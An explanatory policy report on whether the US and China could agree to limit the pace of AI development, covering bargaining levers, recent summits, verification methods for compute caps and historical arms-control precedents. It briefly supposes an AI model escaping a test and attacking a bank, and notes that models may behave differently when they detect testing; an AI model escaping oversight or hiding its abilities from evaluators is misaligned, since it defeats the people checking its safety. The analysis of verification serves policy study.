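A chief executive can delay their own company's models but cannot make rivals do the same. A promise to delay may not even outlast the executive's time in office. Huang, for example, resigned and returned within two weeks in November.

A president can change American export policy quickly. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that Bessent announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in a television interview. BIS, which had issued the rule six weeks before the suspension took effect, did not have to ask for public comment first. The two governments did not publish a joint text of the truce, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. This speed helps a president make a deal but makes the deal easy to abandon. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor could reverse any concession he made by executive action.

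A president cannot repeal a law alone, so Congress could make a promise to limit American development more credible by writing the limit into law. It could also require certain chip controls by law, so that no president could trade them away. That would reassure allies but leave the president with less to offer China. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

The Chinese leadership can impose a limit on every Chinese developer without winning a vote or a lawsuit. Xi will probably begin a fourth term in 2027, so he may still be in power after Trump leaves. But he can withdraw a promise as easily as he made it, and foreign governments might not find out immediately. Chinese businesses treat the suspended rare-earth rules as a continuing risk. A Chambers legal guide advises companies to keep managing their supply chains as if the rules were in force, because the government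 has not abolished them.

The table compares the main levers. The durations are rough, and all of them would shrink if the other side invested more in substitutes.

| Party | What it can withhold | How long the threat would bite | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips and chipmaking machines | At least until Huawei's memory shortage eases, around 2028 | Lost sales, strained alliances, faster Chinese substitution |
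| United States | Remote access to chips | From within months until China has enough chips of its own | Lost business for data centres abroad, Chinese retaliation |
| United States | Leading models | As long as American models are ahead | Lost customers, less trust from allies |
| United States | Access to its market | As long as China needs American buyers | Higher prices for Americans, retaliation against farmers and manufacturers |
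| China | Rare earths and magnets | From within weeks until the mid-2030s, or less with stockpiles | Foreign investment in rival suppliers |
| China | Purchases of chips, aircraft and crops | Until sellers find other buyers | Fewer chips for its own developers, dearer imports |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Cooperation with chip controls | Years, because rival suppliers are hard to build | American penalties, and for the three in Asia weaker protection |
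| Gulf states | Capital, power and sites | Until developers find money and electricity elsewhere | Loss of American chips |
| AI developers | Technical knowledge and political support | As long as officials lack expertise of their own | Government pressure, and in China few means of resisting it |
| Nvidia | Support for the government's chip policy | As long as it dominates the market and has the president's ear | Stricter laws from a hostile Congress |

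## What could governments agree about the pace of AI, and could they check it?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep discussing the dangers of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. Neither had agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI. A pacing agreement would need a limit that both governments could accept and a way for each to check that the other was complying. Governments can already find most large data centres without each other's help, but they cannot yet prove what the chips inside are doing.

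### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not say how either country would show that it was complying. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted to manage particular security risks.

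Trump and Xi revived the idea in 2026. At their Beijing summit in May, they agreed to improve communication about AI risks, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first discussion in September, during trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

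Days later, at their Washington summit, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' official texts nearly match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which schedules the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House version, which schedules it "by November" and calls the technology "super intelligence".

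Accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of that interview.
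- The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view. It mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement, though it does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations.

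These accounts could all be accurate if the leaders exchanged general views and each side publicised the part it liked. But a promise that appears in only one side's account is weak. The September commitments are firmer because both governments published them in almost the same words.

None of these texts limits how fast AI is developed. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but would let companies develop it as fast as they liked. Trump has repeatedly opposed stronger rules. Just before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi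 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents but no separate session of experts. The governments may have counted that conversation as the exchange, or let the deadline pass.

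The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes notes that neither government has said who will staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take the break-in for a deliberate attack unless they received a prompt explanation. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that carries only technical information about shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft and loss of control. It also recommends that both sides use the channel routinely so that it works in an emergency. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the one the two countries' navies and air forces use to discuss safety at sea.

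Sceptics doubt that China would answer a hotline. A contributor to China-US Focus questioned the value of one because earlier hotlines had worked badly. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A working hotline would not slow AI development, but reports shared through it could give both governments the same evidence of how dangerous the technology was becoming.

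### What China has proposed

The Chinese government has made more proposals for international AI rules than the Trump administration, but pacing is not their purpose. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI and stricter tests for riskier systems. It also said every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive blocs and "technological monopolies". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, which would help poorer countries get access to AI. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in global rules.

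None of these proposals includes a cap on compute or a waiting period, partly because China is behind. If both countries froze their AI industries at today's level, the United States would keep about ten times as much compute as China. China would also accept a limit on its models while American export controls continued to limit its chips. Some American advocates of pacing, including Anthropic, want those controls tightened, which helps explain why Chinese state media described the September proposal as containment.

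Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other leading Chinese researchers joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western colleagues in proposing several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants in American law. The scientists could not commit their governments to it, but their statement shows that the idea has support outside the United States.

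Other Chinese experts doubt that a broad agreement is realistic. They recommend starting with dangers that both countries clearly share, through technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and agreed terminology. This approach fits what the two governments have done so far, and would give them some practice at exchanging sensitive information before they tried to limit anything.

### What a pacing agreement could limit

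American proposals before the September summit mostly concerned standards. The Center for American Progress suggested that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore other possible agreements. The day before the talks, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement on standards for developing and testing frontier models, on monitoring them and on human control of autonomous systems. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they also asked for "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed. They did not propose a limit on the pace of AI development, but such a limit would require much of the same verification.

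A pacing agreement could contain one or more of the following terms.

| Term | What it would restrict | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | The number of operations used to train one model | How many chips each country has, and how long they worked on one model |
| Wait between generations | The use of a new model to help develop the next | When developers finished the model, and what they have used it for since |
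| Limit on automated research | The work that AI systems do on their successors | What the AI systems are working on |
| Shared testing | Release or further training of a model that fails | Whether the developer submitted its real model, and whether the model showed its full abilities |
| Mutual pause | All frontier training | Whether anyone is training a large model anywhere |

Some terms would favor one country over the other. An equal cap on training compute would bind American developers first if it were set near what they now use. OpenAI used roughly 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, so Chinese developers could keep increasing their compute for some time before reaching the cap. An American president would have to defend letting them catch up. A mutual pause would preserve the American lead, which the Chinese government would find hard to accept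 without something in return.

Another difficulty with a pause is deciding when to end it. If the parties could keep building data centres during it, each would have far more compute on the last day than on the first, and capabilities might jump once it ended. A pause would therefore have to restrict new chips as well, or end in stages.

Shared testing is closest to what the two governments already discuss, and it doesn't require either to disclose how many chips it owns. It slows development only if a developer must stop after a bad result, rather than publish it and continue. A model that detects that it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

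The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or violations harder to detect. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

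These limits are far stricter than anything governments are discussing. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, took about three times as many operations as the proposed maximum. The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need

10²⁴ / (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or five years, to reach the banned level. Small groups of chips can therefore stay outside the system without much danger, at least until training becomes more efficient.

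Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. It would seem too severe to someone who thinks that developers need only an extra year or two to make their models safe. But anyone designing a milder agreement would face the same detection problems, so the draft is useful even to people who reject its aim.

### How a country could check

An inspector has to find out whether the other country is hiding chips and whether it is following the rules on the chips it has declared, and no single method is enough to check both.

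| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips that have left their declared location | Chips missing from the original register | Makers keep sales records, but the two countries have no shared register |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres and their rough capacity | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is used for | Yes |
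| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and connections at known sites | Hidden sites, and most of what happens between visits | The techniques exist, but no agreement to admit inspectors |
| Recording workloads | Forbidden training on monitored chips | Work on unmonitored chips, or on chips whose owners have tampered with the monitor | Partly, mostly as designs and prototypes |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Only in some countries |

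### Counting chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. So few factories make them that inspectors could compare the number of chips leaving those factories with the number that owners declare. Each chip would have a serial number, and its owner would report every sale, move and breakdown.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips has gone missing and the inspectors check n of them at random, the probability that they discover at least one gap is

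1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved only 100, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

Chips could also help show where they are. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip, the chip uses a secret key to answer, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, which is three times as far. Nvidia has built optional software that works roughly like this. But China would be unlikely to trust a tracking system that an American company controlled. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 chip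 contained hidden features that could track it or shut it down.

The larger problem is chips that were never on the register. Smugglers may have brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the owners have good reason not to declare them. That would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using 100,000 H100s for a month. An amnesty might persuade some owners to come forward. China would have a similar worry about American chips, since it has no independent record of what Nvidia sold in the United States. Any count would become more accurate over time, as older chips broke down or became too slow to matter.

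### Watching data centres from outside

A country can look for large data centres without the host country's permission. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. It needs high-voltage power lines, transformers and a great deal of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Infrared images can show whether the equipment is giving off heat, and if the host country shares its electricity records, they can confirm how much power the site uses.

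Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. If an agreement limited each site to 100,000, that estimate could not show whether Horinger complied. Much of the uncertainty is about which chips are inside, which an inspector could find out in an afternoon.

A country that wanted to hide its chips could spread them out. If it split 100,000 H100s evenly across twenty sites, each site would draw 7.5 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Training one model across many sites is slower and more difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data, but developers have already trained large models across several data centres. Outside observation is therefore less effective against a country willing to accept a worse design to avoid attention than against one that wants to build the largest and most efficient sites.

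### Inspecting data centres

On-site inspectors can count servers, read serial numbers and see how the chips are connected. The connections matter because training a model across many groups of chips requires faster links between the groups than ordinary use does. A group answering users' questions sends out little more than text, while groups training a model together must repeatedly exchange updates to all its weights. An agreement could let countries keep large numbers of chips for ordinary use, as long as only slow cables joined one group to another.

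If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes to update, each group has to send 2 trillion bytes per update, which takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending the data for a training run with 100,000 updates would take about 50 years. The same connection could carry the text of millions of conversations at once.

New training methods could weaken this barrier. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that let groups of chips communicate 500 times less than usual with no loss of quality in small-scale tests. If it worked as well for the trillion-parameter model, the 50 years would shrink to 37 days. The inspectors would then have to insist on slower connections, which might interfere with ordinary use, or find another way to learn what the chips were calculating.

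Inspections would also expose secrets. An inspector could learn how a rival arranges its chips or how many customers it serves, and governments would suspect each other's inspectors of planting listening devices. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic with extensive access, but the company chose to admit them and could ask them to leave. Neither government has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

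### Recording what chips do

Yonadav Shavit described the best-known scheme for checking declared chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. It has four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if the weights change, but from which nobody can reconstruct them.
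2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the order of the data and copies of the unfinished model.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which training run produced them.
4. They repeat randomly chosen parts of that run on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match.

A developer that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have fingerprints it could not explain. To hide the training, it would have to invent a harmless run that produced exactly the same fingerprints, which is practically impossible. Because the calculations could be repeated inside a sealed room, inspectors would not need to take the model away or read its training data.

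The scheme fails if the owner can make a chip store false fingerprints. Some Nvidia chips can already certify which software they are running, but in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge these certificates with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government that owns the data centre could spend far more than that. The scheme would also require changing the software on millions of existing chips.

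Another approach is to leave the chips alone and attach recorders to the cables between them. The recorders could be much simpler than an AI chip, so experts from both countries could examine the whole design. To stop either side from tampering with them, the host country could supply 200 identical recorders and let the inspectors choose 100 to take apart. The host would not know which ones they would choose, so it would risk being caught if it altered even a few.

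In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere found that states could eventually check each other through six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If the layers were fully independent and each had only a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the violation would escape all six less than 2 percent of the time. But Baker and colleagues also found that many of the necessary devices had not been built or tested against a determined opponent. Governments could fund that work now, before agreeing on a limit, which is what the employees who signed the July 2026 letter had asked for.

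### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that machines cannot, such as a company's plans, a hidden site or a discovery that makes training much cheaper. If each person working on a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance per year of telling an inspector, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87 percent for a project with 200 people and 18 percent for one with 20.

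These figures depend on how safe people feel. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets, and an American engineer with a security clearance would face a similar risk. An agreement could require both countries to make such reports legal, pay rewards for them and allow the person's family to leave. California already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. Colleagues also do not decide independently whether to report, because a government can choose unusually loyal people and punish the first who speaks. Inspectors could reduce that problem by interviewing randomly chosen employees in private, so that nobody knew who had told them what.

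AI could make whistleblowers less useful. A developer that automates most of its research needs fewer people to run a secret project, and the calculation shows that a small team is much harder to expose.

### Why automated research is harder to limit than training

Many of these methods can detect evidence of a large training run because it occupies tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks. An inspector who knows how many chips a country has can calculate the largest run it could complete in that time, without needing to understand the model. If the chip count is 20 percent too low, the estimate of the largest run will also be about 20 percent too low.

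Automated research looks much more like ordinary business. An AI agent designing a better training method performs the same kind of calculation as one repairing a customer's website, and the chips, power use and cables can be identical. The inspector can tell them apart only by reading what the agents write, which includes the developer's most valuable secrets and its customers' private data.

Running AI agents also takes far fewer chips than training a model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one. At a tenth of its top speed, an H100 could produce 500 tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, 1,000 H100s could run 10,000 agents around the clock while drawing 1.5 megawatts. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in a month takes 100 times as many chips.

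Those agents would still need to test their ideas, and experiments on large models require a lot of compute. An agreement could therefore restrict automated research by limiting the total compute each developer may use for experiments. Inspectors would check that most of a company's chips were serving customers, perhaps by comparing its records with the customers' own. This would catch a company that used most of its data centre for research, but not one that had found a way to learn a lot from small experiments.

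A waiting period falls between the two. Shavit's proposed fingerprints could show that a new model had been loaded onto a company's research computers too early. But companies may want to sell the model during the wait, as Amodei's proposal would allow, so inspectors would still have to distinguish research from sales. Developers could also delay the start of the wait by continuing to call a model unfinished while their staff used it. Outside evaluators with an employee's access could probably notice this at an American company. Extending the rule to China would require similar access there.

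### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

A cap on compute limits capability only as long as developers need that much compute to reach it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continues, the compute needed after t months is

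C × 2^(−t/8),

where C is the amount needed today. The table applies this to a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations, trained in one month.

| Time from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 150 megawatts |
| 2 years | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 12,500 | 19 megawatts |
| 4 years | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 2.3 megawatts |

In two years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would therefore allow a model that would take eight times as much compute to train today. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to halve the cap every eight months. Negotiators would struggle to agree on each reduction, so the agreement would need a technical body with the power to make the cuts, as MIRI's draft proposes. It would also need a rule for settling disagreements among the experts.

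Lower caps are harder to enforce. If a country hid 10,000 H100s, it would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations with them, but only three days to reach 10²⁴. The lower the cap, the fewer hidden chips an agreement can tolerate, and a low cap requires accounting for nearly every chip. Satellites could easily find the 150-megawatt site in the table, but a 2.3-megawatt site would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary office building with a server room.

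How fast this happens is uncertain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If so, a cap that kept models small would also slow the gains in efficiency, and would stay effective longer than the table suggests. But if AI systems found improvements three times as fast as people do now, the compute needed would halve in less than three months, and a cap would weaken as much in eight months as the table shows it weakening in two years.

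That makes a compute cap most useful as an early measure. The two governments could verify a high cap fairly soon, mainly with satellite images, chip records and visits to the largest sites. It would hold back the biggest training runs for perhaps a few years while engineers built and tested devices to check what chips are doing. If the devices were not ready by then, or one government refused to install them, the cap would still be in force but would no longer slow AI down much.

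## What do earlier export controls and arms agreements show?

Governments have withheld earlier technologies, including machines and software, from rivals, negotiated limits on weapons, and combined domestic bans with international treaties. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own research. Every case differs from AI in some important way, but together they give some evidence of how long controls last, what persuades a rival to accept a limit, and how countries cheat.

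### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to try to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom grew out of postwar talks between the United States, Britain and France, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Its members, eventually 17 countries, kept common lists of restricted goods such as computers and metalworking machines. They had leverage because they made these goods better than the Soviet Union could. But CoCom was only a "gentlemen's agreement" (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*), and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

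The embargo probably delayed the Soviet Union in computing, but nobody knows by how much. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated from leaked KGB documents that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA estimated a longer gap of eight to nine years in semiconductors, nearly the same industry, in 1986, and thought export controls were only "possibly" a cause.

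The Soviet Union had as much trouble using Western technology as getting it. In 1982 a CIA official said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the country's militarily significant Western technology. But Soviet factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new method. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system did more than CoCom to keep the country behind. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello gives the controls more credit, arguing that Western restrictions and the Soviet response to them together widened the technology gap. Both explanations could be right. A country that cannot buy technology openly may steal and copy it, and by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line,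 Western companies had built a better one.

CoCom's members also undermined it. During the 1970s, they granted thousands of exceptions to its lists each year. Meanwhile, the United States kept trying to widen the embargo, and in the 1980s it insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. It also tightened controls to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the invasion of Afghanistan. Its allies resented this because they had agreed only to restrict military technology.

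The best-known breach of CoCom's controls happened in the early 1980s. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Japan's Toshiba Machine sold eight computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard for about $28 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied controllers and software. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. CoCom banned exports of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that its nine-axis machines had only two.

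Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet approaches. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The suppliers were in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, since a company that obeyed the rules lost the sale and the Soviet Union could still buy similar machines from a competitor.

The allies discovered the sale years later. By one account an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it, and by another the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only of supplying parts and software afterwards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported. The Japanese government also banned the company from exporting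 to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more. Even if the whole $28 million had been profit, a company expecting such a penalty would have lost money on average if the chance of discovery was above 28 percent.

In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House blamed weak national laws and opposed congressional bills to punish the two companies. Congress imposed sanctions anyway. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The high figures are suspect because many in the Defense Department leaked intelligence about the case to argue for more spending on submarines, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*.

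An embargo on China is harder than one on the Soviet Union was, because China trades with nearly every country and its companies are good at absorbing and improving foreign technology. But a single successful smuggler does less damage, because AI development requires much more equipment. A shipyard could improve a whole fleet's propellers with eight machines, whereas a leading AI developer needs a hundred thousand chips or more and must replace them every few years.

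### Why limits on encryption collapsed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed it as a munition and required a licence for each export. American companies dominated the world market for computers and software, so the government could keep strong encryption out of most products. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty years and then failed within ten years.

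The rules depended on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the government agreed to approve products with keys of up to 40 bits quickly. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Breaking a 56-bit key, the length in the American standard of 1977, takes

2^(56 − 40) ≈ 65,000 times as long.

By the late 1990s, customers wanted 128-bit encryption keys. Longer keys took almost no extra computation to use, so customers had no technical reason to accept shorter ones.

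The controls also weakened security in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product, so it often sold the weaker one everywhere. By the mid-1990s experts projected billions of dollars in lost sales, according to New America.

Foreign companies and volunteers supplied the strong encryption that American companies could not export. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries, of which at least 167 used strong encryption. A group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the survey, but anyone could check that the products existed. Brokat, a German company, started out by offering stronger encryption than American browsers and went on to win half of the European market for internet banking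 software. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called PGP with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. MIT Press printed its code as a book that computers could scan, and the government did not try to stop publication.

The government relaxed controls on 56-bit encryption products in 1998, and in 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Diffie and Landau add that Congress was close to forcing the change and that the armed forces wanted to buy secure commercial products.

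AI chips are much harder to replace than encryption software because they can't be downloaded. Published model weights are more like encryption software, since they can spread as easily as PGP did.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an international authority would have controlled the materials and factories needed to make bombs. Violators would have faced "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto. The United States would have given up its weapons in stages as the controls came into force.

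Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to check on one another afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project and admit outsiders while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret.

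The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that in November 1946 he agreed to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were criticising its absence. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb project. Without a deal, Stalin could expect to have a bomb within a few years, so an American offer that would have stopped him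 from catching up was worth little to him. He had one by August 1949.

China's government might see a freeze on AI in the same way. But in 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not. Today the United States and China both have advanced models, the American lead is short, and neither has a system as decisive as the bomb. Under a deal, each would give up a system it might build, which may be easier than surrendering a weapon it already has.

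### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The United States had more success in 1921, when it invited the other naval powers to Washington. Congress had approved the largest naval building programme in American history, and Britain and Japan did not want to pay to match it. President Warren Harding planned to negotiate politely first and, if the others refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!", according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

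The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most construction of battleships and required the signatories to scrap many they already had. It limited the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as large as the defending one. The American fleet would have been 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70 percent, just below that level, but was 1.67 times as large at 60 percent.

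Japan accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in most of the western Pacific. Without good bases nearby, an American fleet would arrive weaker. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that the American negotiator, Charles Evans Hughes, gave up little with this concession because he believed Congress would never pay for the bases. Hughes also had access to decoded Japanese cables. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) reports that they helped him hold Japan to its minimum position, though the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that they mostly confirmed what newspapers were already reporting.

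Governments cut their naval budgets and scrapped the ships as promised. Their navies then competed in ships that the treaty restricted less tightly, especially cruisers and submarines. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to these ships but still allowed Japan only a little over 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio both humiliating and dangerous. An assassin shot the prime minister who had pushed the 1930 treaty through, and opponents of the limits gradually took control of the navy. Japan demanded parity, walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and secretly built the world's most powerful battleships.

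The treaty lasted as long as Japanese leaders thought they gained more from saving money and keeping good relations than they lost by accepting a lower naval rank. Its limits also suited battleships, which changed slowly, took years to build and were easy to see in harbour. Negotiators setting a ratio between American and Chinese AI would have to choose a measure that could be out of date within a year.

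### The missile agreements of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit two kinds of weapon that satellites could count. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Soviet Union had been adding missiles faster, and the United States was ahead in missile defence. President Nixon's officials had justified the costly American defence system to Congress partly as something to trade.

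Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar at a Siberian site near Krasnoyarsk where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then agreed to take the radar down. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build a wider missile defence.

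The freeze on launchers held too, but it did not stop the arms race. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and the agreement did not limit warheads. The United States put three on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union soon did the same. Better algorithms would weaken a cap on AI compute in a similar way.

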